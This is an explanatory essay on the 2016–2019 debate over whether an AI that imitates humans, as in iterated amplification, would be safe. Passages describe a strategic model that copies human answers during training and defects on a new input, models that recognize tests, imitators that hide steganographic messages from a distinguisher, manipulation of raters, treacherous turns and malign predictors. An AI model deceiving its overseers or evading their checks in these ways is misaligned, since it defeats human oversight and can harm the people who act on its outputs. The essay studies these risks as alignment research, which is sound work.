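# Would a capable imitator of a human be safe? The dispute over iterated amplification, 2016 to 2019, and its sequel

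## Iterated amplification and the imitator inside it

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to do work too hard for a person to do or judge, while preserving the person's intentions. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build systems that try to do what their operators want), developed it in essays from about 2016. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei then tried a small version at the AI company OpenAI, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

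Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who has help from copies of an earlier model, then repeats the step with copies of the improved model. Much of its appeal comes from the imitation, because a machine that does only what a careful, decent person would do seems about as safe as that person. From 2016 to 2019, a small group of researchers argued over whether this is true. A very capable imitator might carry over the person's motives, or training might produce a system with different aims whose outputs merely look human.

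### The procedure

Iterated amplification starts with a person, H, and a weak model, A0, which may answer at random. H gets a question, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and breaks it into subquestions, such as what each design costs and who loses service. H passes each subquestion to a copy of A0, reads the replies and composes an answer. Christiano and colleagues call the combination of H and the copies Amplify(H, A0). At first the copies return nonsense, so Amplify(H, A0) is in effect H working alone.

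In the distillation step, a learning algorithm trains a new model, A1, on many questions and Amplify(H, A0)'s answers to them, so that A1 can produce such answers quickly and without H. H then works with copies of A1. Amplify(H, A1) can handle somewhat harder questions because A1 deals with the easy parts, and another model, A2, learns to reproduce what Amplify(H, A1) does. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), a critique of the method, gives the rule as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

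In theory, the amount of human thought behind each answer grows quickly. Suppose that H always consults two copies and that distillation loses nothing. Then A1 stands in for one person, A2 for three people (H and two copies of A1), A3 for seven, and An for 2ⁿ − 1. After twenty rounds, the model stands in for more than a million people. Each round needs only a small improvement. Christiano and colleagues require only that H with several copies does better than one copy alone. If ten copies together do just 10 percent better, the next model still has something to learn.

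Iterated amplification most closely resembles AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, in which a network learns to predict the moves chosen by a slow search that the network itself guides. The rules of a game determine who won, but iterated amplification has no outside score, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and weighs the replies. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) accordingly presented the technique as a way to specify goals by showing how to break tasks down, without labelled data or a reward function.

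In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm took the role of H, the human, on five puzzles, such as applying a permutation of 64 items many times or finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A second model learned to predict how the algorithm splits questions and combines replies, so the algorithm had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per puzzle. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the puzzles almost as quickly as ordinary training, using about twice the computation per question. Christiano and colleagues concede that the experiments do not show whether people can break down messy real tasks. The experiments also tell us very little about motives, because we wouldn't expect a small network trained on such puzzles to have any.

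Each round of training uses a single step of decomposition, and the final model does not contain the tree of people and subquestions. The model may end up solving the task "in a totally different way" from the one H used, as Christiano and colleagues put it. They count this as a strength, because solving a problem whole is often much more efficient than solving it in pieces. It also means that the model may not follow H's sensible, inspectable procedure, even though that procedure produced its training data.

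### HCH, the ideal behind the procedure

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, describes what the procedure would be if every copy were perfect. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on forever. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano credits the idea of using a recursive acronym to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became his chief critic.

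The idea of a fixed point connects HCH to training. If a model already answers every question just as H would with that model's help, another round of amplification and distillation changes nothing. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, identifies HCH as this fixed point, and adds in a footnote that reaching it would take a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Any real model falls short of HCH on some inputs, and nobody chooses which ones.

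A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that even the ideal process probably has many fixed points, some of them strange. For example, if Hugh forwards every question unchanged and reports the answer he gets back, any set of answers satisfies the definition. Building up from a particular A0 is less ambiguous, because each round is then a finite tree with definite contents.

Hubinger splits the safety question in two. Outer alignment is the question of whether we would like a model that pursued the training objective, which here means whether we would like HCH. His case for optimism is that HCH consists entirely of humans whom the designers choose and instruct, so all the optimization in it should come from those humans. (Whether many aligned copies make an aligned whole is disputed separately.) Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the objective.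 The argument about imitators is almost entirely about inner alignment.

### Imitation, reward and approval

The distillation step can use different training methods. With imitation, the model learns to output what the demonstrator, here H assisted by the copies, would output. With reward, the model learns to output whatever scores highest, and the score may depend on consequences in the world. Approval is a kind of reward in which the overseer, a person with or without assistance, rates each output by how good it looks.

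Every reward score is a proxy. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to maximize users' reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with real benefit. If optimized too hard, such a system may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Having a human approve each output reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On Daniel Filan's podcast in 2021, Christiano discussed an AI that writes his emails. He could rate each email when he reads it, but a system that has sent a hundred billion emails may know far better than he does which ones work. He could instead wait for the reply, or look back on the friendship after three years. Waiting makes the email easier to judge but gives the system more room to manipulate his judgement.

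Imitation appears to avoid this problem. An answer more persuasive than the one H would have given counts as an error, so training does not reward finding a strange output that a rater happens to like. But a plain imitator cannot do more than the person it copies. Amplification was supposed to remove that limit without bringing back the search for high scores.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes one way the search could come back regardless. Suppose H runs many copies on a problem and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distilling that habit produces a model that is good at quickly generating plans H accepts, and after a few rounds perhaps one that is very good at manipulating H. This problem comes from what H does during amplification. The critique raises "no real objections" to distillation itself, and treats whether it works as more an empirical question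 than a theoretical one.

Christiano did not limit iterated amplification to imitation. *Humans Consulting HCH* defines one variant that predicts the human and another that maximizes the human's evaluation. His intuition was that the maximizing variant could probably match the ability of the underlying learning algorithm, while the predicting one probably could not. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, he said he normally pictured distillation as learning to do well on a reward function defined by the overseer. The imitation version, which Hubinger calls imitative amplification, is therefore one form of iterated amplification, and arguably not the one Christiano most expected to be used. But it has the simplest argument for safety, so it is the natural place to test whether that argument holds.

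### How training scores an imitator

An imitator assigns a probability to each answer the demonstrator might give. The imitation loss is the training score that measures how far off these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the demonstrator's answer, averaged over the recorded questions. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2, and a lower loss is better.

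Say the demonstrator, faced many times with the same yes-or-no question, answers "yes" half the time, and the model expects "yes" with probability 3/4. Each "yes" costs the model log₂(4/3), about 0.42 bits, and each "no" costs log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is about 1.21 bits. A perfect model would still score 1 bit, because the demonstrator's choice is a coin flip. The excess of 0.21 bits is the KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another:

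KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log₂( P(a) / Q(a) )

Here P is the demonstrator's distribution, Q is the model's, and the sum runs over the possible answers a. The order of P and Q matters, because the same numbers give about 0.19 bits when answers are sampled from the model and predicted using the demonstrator's distribution.

That difference becomes very large when one of the two never gives an answer that the other sometimes gives. Suppose a model gives 1 percent of its probability to an answer the demonstrator would never give, and otherwise matches the demonstrator perfectly. In the order that imitation training uses, the penalty is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits. In the reverse order, it is infinite. Imitation training therefore penalizes a model heavily for ruling out things the person does, but only lightly for sometimes doing things the person never would.

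### Two models with the same score

Suppose the record holds 10,000 questions about transit planning with H's answers, and training has produced two candidate models. The faithful model pursues H's ends, so it works out what would serve the riders by H's standards and answers accordingly. The strategic model has some other objective, such as controlling as much computing hardware as possible. It works out what H would say and gives that answer, because training would alter a model that answered differently. Both models search for ways to reach an objective, which makes them mesa-optimizers, a term that dates from 2019.

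If both models give probability 1/2 to each of H's recorded answers, each has a loss of exactly 1 bit. The loss depends only on the probabilities given to the recorded answers, so two models that agree on those probabilities get the same loss, however different their inner workings are. Recording more questions of the same sort leaves their losses equal as long as the models agree on those too.

Only a new input can reveal a difference in behaviour. Suppose question 10,001 is whether the city should hand its data centre over to the planning system, with no later review. The faithful model again gives H's cautious answer probability 1/2, while the strategic model gives it one in a thousand and recommends the handover. The losses on this question are 1 bit and about 10 bits, but the gap averaged over all 10,001 questions is roughly 0.0009 bits. If the question first comes up in real use, the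 city may already have acted on the advice by the time anyone notices the difference. Christiano made much the same point to Filan, saying that good average performance in training gives no protection against a system that works well except that on one in every quadrillion decisions it starts killing people. A new input may also fail to reveal the difference, because a strategic model that recognizes a test can go on giving H's answer.

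The remaining option is to inspect the model's computation, and Hubinger suggests checking it for a property he calls myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by how closely it matches a fixed standard, such as the answer HCH would give, and not by the output's consequences. The strategic model lacks this property however well it scores, but people can only discover this if they can read its computation.

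The example shows that the loss cannot rule out the strategic model. It gives no reason to think that training would ever produce that model, or would produce it more often than the faithful one. The participants disagreed about how likely that was.

### The participants

Christiano received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and later moved to the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued that aligning advanced AI is very hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, worked on whether a powerful predictor could contain goals of its own. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, repeatedly questioned Christiano about whether an imitator would be corrigible, meaning disposed to keep its operators informed and in control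 and not to resist correction. Christiano offered money for criticism in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) and gave Dai $5,000 for arguing that corrigibility would be hard to learn in small pieces. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, asked in 2019 whether imitation learning is unsafe after all. Evan Hubinger, at MIRI by 2020, contributed much of the vocabulary now used to discuss the worry about inner alignment. Michael Cohen, of the University of Oxford, has argued that advanced imitators of humans would very likely be safe.

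Despite their dispute, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on some basic points. Christiano told AI Impacts that if he and MIRI's researchers were shown a set of finished systems and knew everything about their behaviour, they would probably pick out the same ones as aligned. He told Filan that he was "broadly on the same page as Eliezer" about the core of the problem, which is getting a very powerful system to simply give someone a strawberry when that is what the person wants. But he put more weight than Yudkowsky on aligned systems keeping pace with unaligned ones. He also thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance, and believed MIRI put the chance close to zero.

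In March 2018, MIRI's website published a critique by Yudkowsky that includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that he could find no concrete setup, with all the free choices fixed at once, in which the whole scheme works. He granted that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly that human's alignment properties, but denied that the same holds for a system trained to maximize a human's approval. He also doubted that ordinary machine learning could produce a copy anywhere near exact enough.

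## Copying the user's actions, and the first objections, 2015 to 2016

Christiano had worried about inexact copies well before Yudkowsky's 2018 critique. In his essay *Against mimicry*, he considered a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. He thought the idea was more sensible than it first looks, but seriously flawed. Arbital, a website for technical explanations that carried his blog on AI control, has an undated copy of the essay, but Taylor had cited a follow-up to it by March 2016.

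### The case for a copycat

The copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. The same argument rules out most other catastrophes, and nobody has to write down what people value or list the outcomes to avoid.

Christiano thought he could answer the obvious objections. A user is never in the AI's situation, but can operate the machine by remote control, so that the user's outputs have the same format as the AI's. If the user sees things that the AI can't, the AI predicts the user's behaviour from its own sensor readings. If the user is bad at the job, as most people would be at steering a robot's joints by hand, the AI can imitate a user who has help from another AI that handles the basic motions. Iterated amplification repeats this step. Predicting a person need not be a roundabout way of solving a problem,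 because the predictor can use ordinary tools, such as a planning algorithm to predict which plan the person will choose.

Much of machine learning already worked by copying people, as Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?*. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation and transcription systems copy translators and transcribers. The main exceptions were game-playing programs and other systems that learn from rewards. Christiano expected that the copying techniques might stop working, and that developers would then replace or augment them. He did not expect the techniques to become dangerous as they grew more powerful, so in February 2016 he was mostly worried about what might come after imitation. His examples give only weak support for the safety of imitation itself, because copying a label requires much less than copying a person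 who makes plans.

### A robot that learns to fail

The serious objection in *Against mimicry* concerns a copy that lacks some of the original's abilities. In its example, a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 percent of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 percent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks nearly the same as the person's failures.

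Each trial ends in a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person's probabilities for these are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot never produces a fast stack, but it can divide its trials between slow stacks and collapses in any proportion. If a share q of its trials ends in a collapse, the chance that one robot trial and one separate human trial have the same outcome is 0.05q. This chance is zero if the robot always stacks slowly and highest, at 5 percent, if its trials always end in a collapse, so the robot that matches the person most often never stacks the blocks.

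KL divergence gives the same result in one order and no result in the other. KL(robot‖human) measures how badly the human's distribution predicts the robot's behaviour. For a robot that always fails, it is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. For a robot that always stacks slowly, or does so even once in a thousand trials, it is infinite, because the human never stacks slowly. KL(human‖robot), the order that imitation training uses, is infinite for every possible robot, because the human usually stacks fast and the robot never does, so it can't rank the robots.

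| Robot | Trials in which the blocks get stacked | Chance of matching a human trial | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) | Accuracy of an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 5% | 4.3 bits | infinite | 97.5% |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 95% | 0.25% | infinite | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The problem remains even without the infinities. Suppose the robot could manage a fast stack once in a million trials. KL(human‖robot) is then finite, and it is lowest, at about 18.6 bits, if the robot fails in all its other trials. It is about 18.9 bits if the robot fails exactly as often as the human and otherwise stacks slowly. Minimising the divergence therefore still favours the robot that almost always fails, though by a small margin.

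Christiano also claimed that always failing makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the human. This is only partly true. If the robot always fails, an ideal judge who sees a single trial, equally likely to be the robot's or the human's, identifies the source 97.5 percent of the time. The judge does just as well if the robot fails 5 percent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. So this measure allows a useful robot but doesn't favor it.

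The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the human never does. That breaks the copycat's guarantee, and Christiano adds that "we don't even want such a guarantee". An imperfect copy has to differ from the original somewhere, and someone or something has to decide which differences are acceptable. The trainer knows that a standing tower matters more than speed, but a record of the human's actions doesn't contain that ranking.

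Christiano's fallback was to maximize a score. The score could apply to outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers from a person's behaviour the reward the person is pursuing, then pursues it. Or a rater could score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He called maximization sensible and the only response anyone really understood at the time. But it brings back some of the dangers the copycat was supposed to avoid, so he thought fixing imitation directly was worth trying.

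Michael Cohen rejected the objection in 2019, in the discussion under his post *Just Imitate Humans?*, which asks whether many fast imitations of people could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. He didn't see why an approximation to ideal Bayesian prediction would fail. Such a predictor considers many hypotheses about how the person chooses actions and reweights them as it observes the person's actions, which drives down KL(human‖imitator). Cohen granted that with too little data, or a bad approximation, the imitator could fail as the robot does. Otherwise, he argued, it would learn every human ability it was capable of learning. He called the complaint that we would really prefer it to solve the task "just a wish for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He has held to his broader position since. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025)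 disputes a series of arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction.

Cohen's reply works better for text than for robots. His imitator types at a keyboard, and a computer can type any string that a person can. In the block-stacking task, a predictor could correctly give a fast stack a probability of 95 percent, but a slow arm couldn't carry out that prediction. A text imitator can still lack knowledge or computing power, though. If the person always solves a certain kind of puzzle and the imitator can't, it has to spread its probability over answers that are mostly wrong. Bayesian prediction determines how to spread it, given the evidence, but doesn't account for which wrong answers would do the most harm.

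### Meeting halfway

Christiano's attempted repair, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, has the human carry out the task in a way that is easy for the AI to imitate. He hoped to combine imitation, which suits a system strong enough to reproduce human behaviour, with approval, which suits one too weak to fool its overseer. A practical system might suit neither method, because it might be able to manipulate people before it can imitate them.

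The repair is a game with three players. Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI in training, and Eva is a second AI that looks at a piece of work and guesses which of them produced it. The task might be to write an explanatory document of a certain clarity. Arthur's training rewards him when Eva mistakes his work for Hugh's. Hugh must accomplish the task every time, but he otherwise tries to make his work look like Arthur's. Assuming Eva can learn to tell success from failure, Arthur can't do well by failing. In generative adversarial training, the 2014 method that this game extends, one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them, but the source of the genuine examples does nothing to help the imitator.

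Hugh would slow down and take 10 seconds to stack the blocks, succeeding each time, and Arthur can do the same. Once both always produce slow stacks, the KL divergence between them is zero in either direction, and Eva can only guess which is which.

Christiano's case for the game's safety is that its scores depend only on Eva's guesses. Nobody trains Arthur to bring about any result in the outside world, and Hugh is the one who decides how to get the task done. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she can take it as a sign that Arthur produced it. Training then steers Arthur away from such actions. The operators can also reject any action that Eva thinks is probably Arthur's.

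Playing the game for every decision would take too much human work, so Arthur would normally just act. Occasionally, at random or because another system flags a possible mistake, everything pauses before Arthur's action x takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing x, and can question Eva about how she will judge. He then produces his own action, x′. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which. If she is right, she gets 1 and Arthur gets −1, and if she is wrong, the payoffs are reversed. Arthur chooses x to do as well as possible in this game, assuming the check will take place.

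Such a system can do only what Christiano calls the intersection of Hugh and Arthur. Training breaks down if Eva can divide all the ways of doing the task into two groups, one containing no method Hugh can learn and the other none Arthur can learn. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, a system limited to their intersection can't move at all. To reach Arthur's full ability, Christiano proposed bootstrapping, in which each trained system helps produce the next. He was less sure that this would work here than for systems trained on approval.

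A companion essay, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* on Arbital, shows what Hugh's part would involve. Christiano compares his game to a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, in which a program repeatedly learns a rule that separates an expert's behaviour from its own, then trains to satisfy that rule. If the expert in a video game sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do, the rule may become "if it collects a star, it's a human". The program then spends its effort on stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score by other means. In Christiano's version, Hugh is the expert. He notices the rule, stops collecting stars and keeps playing for a high score while Eva learns a new rule. This is easy if the rule is a short list of weights that Hugh can read. If the human and the AI take very different routes through the game, Hugh may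 need an AI assistant to move a character for him, following instructions such as "move to point X".

So the repair depends on Hugh understanding what Eva has learned. In *imitation and justification*, Christiano suggested that the human and the AI should each explain their actions, and that the AI should imitate the explanations too. A program that learns Go this way could learn the reason for a move even if the position the move guards against never arises in the recorded games. Eva could also give low scores to complicated actions that don't serve any goal a human would claim to have. But Christiano still saw a central difficulty in that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem, and he did not expect this to change fundamentally as AI improved.

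In the 2019 discussion, Cohen thought the scheme might get "the worst of both worlds", or at least do no better than plain imitation. He also suggested that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world and switch Eva off, then largely withdrew the point. In existing adversarial training, Eva's verdict affects the imitator only by adjusting its parameters, and the imitator has no belief that the verdict depends on the state of the world. He left open whether the incentive could arise in other designs.

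Cohen is right about performance, since the intersection may be much weaker than Hugh or Arthur alone. But the scheme makes failure easier to see. If Arthur can't do the task and Eva can recognize success, she can still tell him from Hugh, so the trainers know that the copy isn't ready. By contrast, the block-stacking robot can be useless and still have the best available score.

### Looking for a safe way to score imitation

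In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI included "robust human imitation" among eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They argue that completely specifying human goals looks impossibly hard, but that a system might safely and usefully aim to do what a trusted person would have done with time to think. They warn that even this aim could go wrong if, for example, the system operated on the person's brain to find out more exactly what they would have done. They ask for a score that anyone can measure and that improves whenever the imitation does.

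In Taylor and colleagues' formal version, a system gets a question x in ordinary language and has to return an answer y of the sort a particular person would give. It learns from a large collection of that person's earlier questions and answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). They want a statistical guarantee that the system eventually gives good answers robustly. The guarantees they have in mind across the agenda include making no significant mistakes after a certain period, which a low average loss can't ensure.

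Taylor's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, on Arbital, compares two ways to train such a system. The first is adversarial training, with a distinguisher in Eva's position. This makes some failures obvious. If people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can detect this by checking the solutions. And if an efficient procedure for imitating the person exists, the imitator can score well by using it.

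But the distinguisher may be too weak. Taylor and colleagues point out that if it can judge grammar but not content, training will only make the answers grammatical. Even a very strong distinguisher can miss differences that matter. In Taylor's example, an imitator produces photos of cat drawings, as the humans do, but hides messages in them (steganography). The lowest-order bits of an ordinary image are close to random, so the imitator could encrypt a message with a third party's public key and put the result there. Without the matching private key, the distinguisher has no effective way to tell these pictures from ordinary ones, even if it is more intelligent than the imitator. Adversarial training would then neither reward nor punish the messages.

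The second method, which Taylor calls retrodiction, works like the imitation loss, except that the score may use an estimate of the probability the imitator assigned to the person's real answer. Taylor lists "no steganography problem" as its advantage. An imitator that always filled the low-order bits with a message would assign almost no probability to the random bits in the person's real pictures, and so score very badly. The protection is weaker against rare messages, because the score only lightly penalizes an imitator for occasionally doing what the person never does.

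Retrodiction also makes it hard to know whether an imitator is bad in absolute terms. A loss of 40 bits per answer might be nearly perfect if the person's answers vary a lot, or very poor if they hardly vary, and usually nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A distinguisher would catch the Sudoku failure, but retrodiction might show only a somewhat higher loss.

Another flaw is that a behaviour can be easy to imitate but hard to score. Suppose the person secretly picks two large prime numbers and writes down their product. An imitator can do the same quickly. But to show afterwards that a particular product was a likely answer, it may have to recover the two primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Variational autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct the hidden choices behind their data, have this limit. Taylor and colleagues consider them promising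 but note that they can efficiently imitate a person only with "reversible" algorithms, which they call "a fairly strict limitation". An adversarial imitator can in principle use any algorithm.

A trainer could instead score only the aspects of behaviour that matter. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (March 2016), Taylor, posting as jessicat, suggests matching selected averages of the person's behaviour, a technique called moment matching. If the answers are numbers, the imitator might fit a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the person's answers, and draw its own answers from that curve. This reproduces some features and loses others. For example, if a person answers 10 half the time and 20 the other half, the answers have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. About 38 percent of the imitator's answers would fall between 12.5 and 17.5, where the person never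 answers.

In a less trivial version, the imitator infers a reward function by modeling the person as someone who pursues it with random errors. It then imitates the person by pursuing that reward with the same kind of errors. Taylor also suggests adding the full probability score to a score for selected features. Both would be proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probabilities, and the sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper.

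Selective scoring can fix the problem with the block-stacking robot. If the score considers only whether the tower stands at the end, a robot that stacks slowly in 95 percent of trials and fails in the rest matches the human perfectly. But the score then also ignores what the robot's arm does to everything else on the table. Taylor admits that, in general, an AI may be acting dangerously wherever it isn't doing a task as a human would. The version with a reward function has another weakness. Taylor and colleagues note that people are often irrational or ill-informed, so they aren't really maximizing a reward. A wrong model of the person could lead to edge instantiation, in which the option that scores best is an extreme one that nobody had in mind.

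### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky made an objection of this sort to Christiano's Arbital post on act-based agents. Christiano used that name, which he credited to Yudkowsky, for systems that imitate their users, seek their approval or serve their short-term preferences. He argued that such systems tolerate many mistakes, because even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that a user wouldn't kill himself, approve of being killed or want it as a step towards something else. He pictured the right behaviour at the centre of a large crater of good-enough behaviours, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating him. In his view, a system that lands anywhere in the crater eventually ends up in the same place. The drawback is that the system has only as much foresight as its user, who must remain able to evaluate its decisions, even if he needs a few days for one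 that the AI makes in seconds.

Christiano reported Yudkowsky's objection in a comment under the post. A system that predicts humans might generalize that people take whichever action maximizes expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. But the system might be slightly wrong about what people value or how they weigh possibilities. It could then conclude that killing the users maximizes this incorrect utility, predict that a human would kill them, and do so itself.

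Christiano thought this was clearly a bad prediction of what a human would do, and comically bad to a human eye. For him, the main question was how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, and whether the error seems obvious to us only because we are humans predicting other humans. He still believed it was "pretty easy" to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that kill them.

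Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought this depended on how the system picks its actions. If it samples from a known distribution of human actions, then actions near the good-enough ones may well be good too. If it searches for the action with the highest score, it is still likely to run into unforeseen extremes, which could easily be catastrophic. Carey's point counts against the fallback in *Against mimicry*, in which a robot that can't copy its user maximizes a score instead of sampling from human actions.

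Christiano's answer is fairly convincing for a system that has misunderstood people, since evidence about people can correct the misunderstanding. But it doesn't apply to a system that predicts people correctly and chooses its outputs to serve its own aim.

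## Predictors with aims of their own, 2016 to 2017

Imitation training rewards only accuracy, so any aim of a predictor's own must come from something other than that reward. Critics suggested that a predictor might need a goal-directed part to manage its own thinking, or that it might come to include an agent among the hypotheses it uses to explain its data.

### An optimizer that directs attention

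Cohen and Hutter trace the first idea to an August 2008 essay by Yudkowsky about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. People kept telling him that an oracle would need no goals. He replied that it needs goals to decide how to think, including what information to gather, which methods to try and how to improve its own code. He thought people overlooked this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though it relies on a highly optimized brain and watch. He considered a powerful optimizer without human values very scary, even if its only goal was to answer questions. It might, for example, fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

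Cohen and Hutter restate the argument as it applies to imitators. Predicting a person well sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention, and those decisions serve the goal of accuracy. Most goals are easier to reach with complete control over humanity, so the part of the imitator that directs attention will seek it.

They answer first that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, and that seizing power makes most sense for long-term ones. Their main reply is that the attention director would believe its choices affect only the computation that produces the prediction. It has to know a great deal about the Earth, because it helps to predict people there, but its job only requires knowing how its choices affect that computation. A model in which those choices also affect the outside world has to specify how, including for choices the director has never made, and knowledge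 of physics doesn't supply this. The narrower model also fits everything the director has seen, because engineers build computers so that a running computation has almost no effect on its surroundings until it produces an output. A learner that prefers simple explanations would therefore keep the narrower model, and a director with that model has no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world.

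This reply depends on the system learning only from the accuracy of its predictions. If developers later train the same network on the results of its actions, the narrow model no longer fits the evidence. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitators and consider highly competent long-term planning agents a serious danger.

### Optimization daemons

By 2016, critics called an optimizer that forms inside another system a "daemon" of the process that produced it, the term used in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*. Natural selection optimized DNA for copying itself, and in one case this produced brains that pursue goals. At first those goals correlated with reproduction, but they stopped tracking it reliably after people began to share ideas and their abilities grew rapidly. In the same way, heavy optimization inside an AI might produce a component that seeks more of something that once correlated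 with available memory, and that component might take over the system.

LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital page to "probably" 2016 and finds a similar idea in a message Wei Dai posted on 31 December 2003. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* treats "optimization daemon" as an earlier name for a mesa-optimizer.

Arbital lists four conditions and asks for at least one of them wherever optimization takes place:

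- The optimization is reliably too weak to create a daemon.
- The thing under optimization is too limited to contain one, as with a three-layer network that has no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating daemons.
- Any optimizers it does create share all its goals and safety properties.

A strong imitator would have trouble with the first two, since copying a person who makes plans probably requires heavily optimizing a very flexible network. But the evolutionary analogy is weak evidence of how often daemons arise, because Arbital gives only one example from the millions of species that natural selection has produced.

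### A predictor that considers every program

Christiano's argument, in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), is about an ideal predictor. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The weight of a data string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). No computer can carry out this sum, but theorists use it as a standard for what good prediction would be.

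Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If one program is 1,000 bits long and another with the same output so far is 980 bits long, the shorter one gets 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight. If the two then output different next bits, the predictor follows the shorter program almost entirely, regardless of why either program produces its output.

### Agents inside short programs

In Christiano's example, people connect a camera to such a predictor and use its predictions to make economically important decisions. A straightforward program for predicting the camera's data might simulate the laws of physics, then specify where in the universe to find the camera and how to read it. The laws may have a short description, but picking out the Earth and then one sensor takes many more bits. Christiano concluded that a different kind of program might do better.

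He then argued that programs containing agents can be very short. If simple rules run for long enough, life may evolve and spread until agents control most of the simulated world. He guessed that a Turing machine, a basic mathematical model of a computer, could produce such a world with only two to four internal states. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later restatement, uses Conway's Game of Life as an example, in which a few fixed rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. This step of the argument assumes that life arises easily in simple worlds.

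The agents also need a motive. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that predictors elsewhere give their world a lot of weight. They could then influence people's decisions by influencing the predictions behind them. Even if only one civilization in a thousand tries this, singling out that case adds only about 10 bits to the description.

The inhabitants also have to influence the program's output. A rule in the program turns some part of the simulated world into output bits, but the inhabitants can't observe that rule. Christiano assumed that they could work out the simplest candidate rules and write their message in every place those rules would use. In a grid that began with a single active cell, for example, they might use that cell.

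The agents would decide what to write by simulating other civilizations, finding the places where someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, and picking one of those data streams to imitate. Christiano called this the anthropic update. It gives the agents a shortlist, whereas the honest program has to locate its camera among everything in the universe. He reasoned that no forecast can beat, on average over all such streams, one that uses their true distribution, so the agents' share of the weight should tend to grow as data comes in. This assumes that an honest program can't get the same shortlist using just as few bits.

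Finally, the agents predict accurately until a false prediction would benefit them, and then they make the false prediction. This is a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it would gain from betrayal. It works only if the users act on the prediction before they find out that it is wrong.

Christiano thought the agents' initial share of the weight could plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to 20 to 30 bits. He believed they probably made up the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone used it for an important decision. But Cohen and Hutter note that he considers the argument possibly correct, but not likely to be, for the advanced AI systems people will build.

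### Predicting a person in a sealed room

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies the argument to imitation. In its example, a person will think in a sealed room for a year and then write an answer, and the operators ask a predictor for that answer now instead of waiting. An honest program works out what the person would write, and so do the agents inside a disguised program. The two programs give the same predictions until the answer is one the agents would like to replace.

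A good record doesn't protect against this, for the same reason that the imitation loss couldn't distinguish the faithful transit model from the strategic one. If the two programs gave every recorded answer the same probability, then by Bayes' rule the record doesn't change the odds between them, which still depend only on the programs' lengths.

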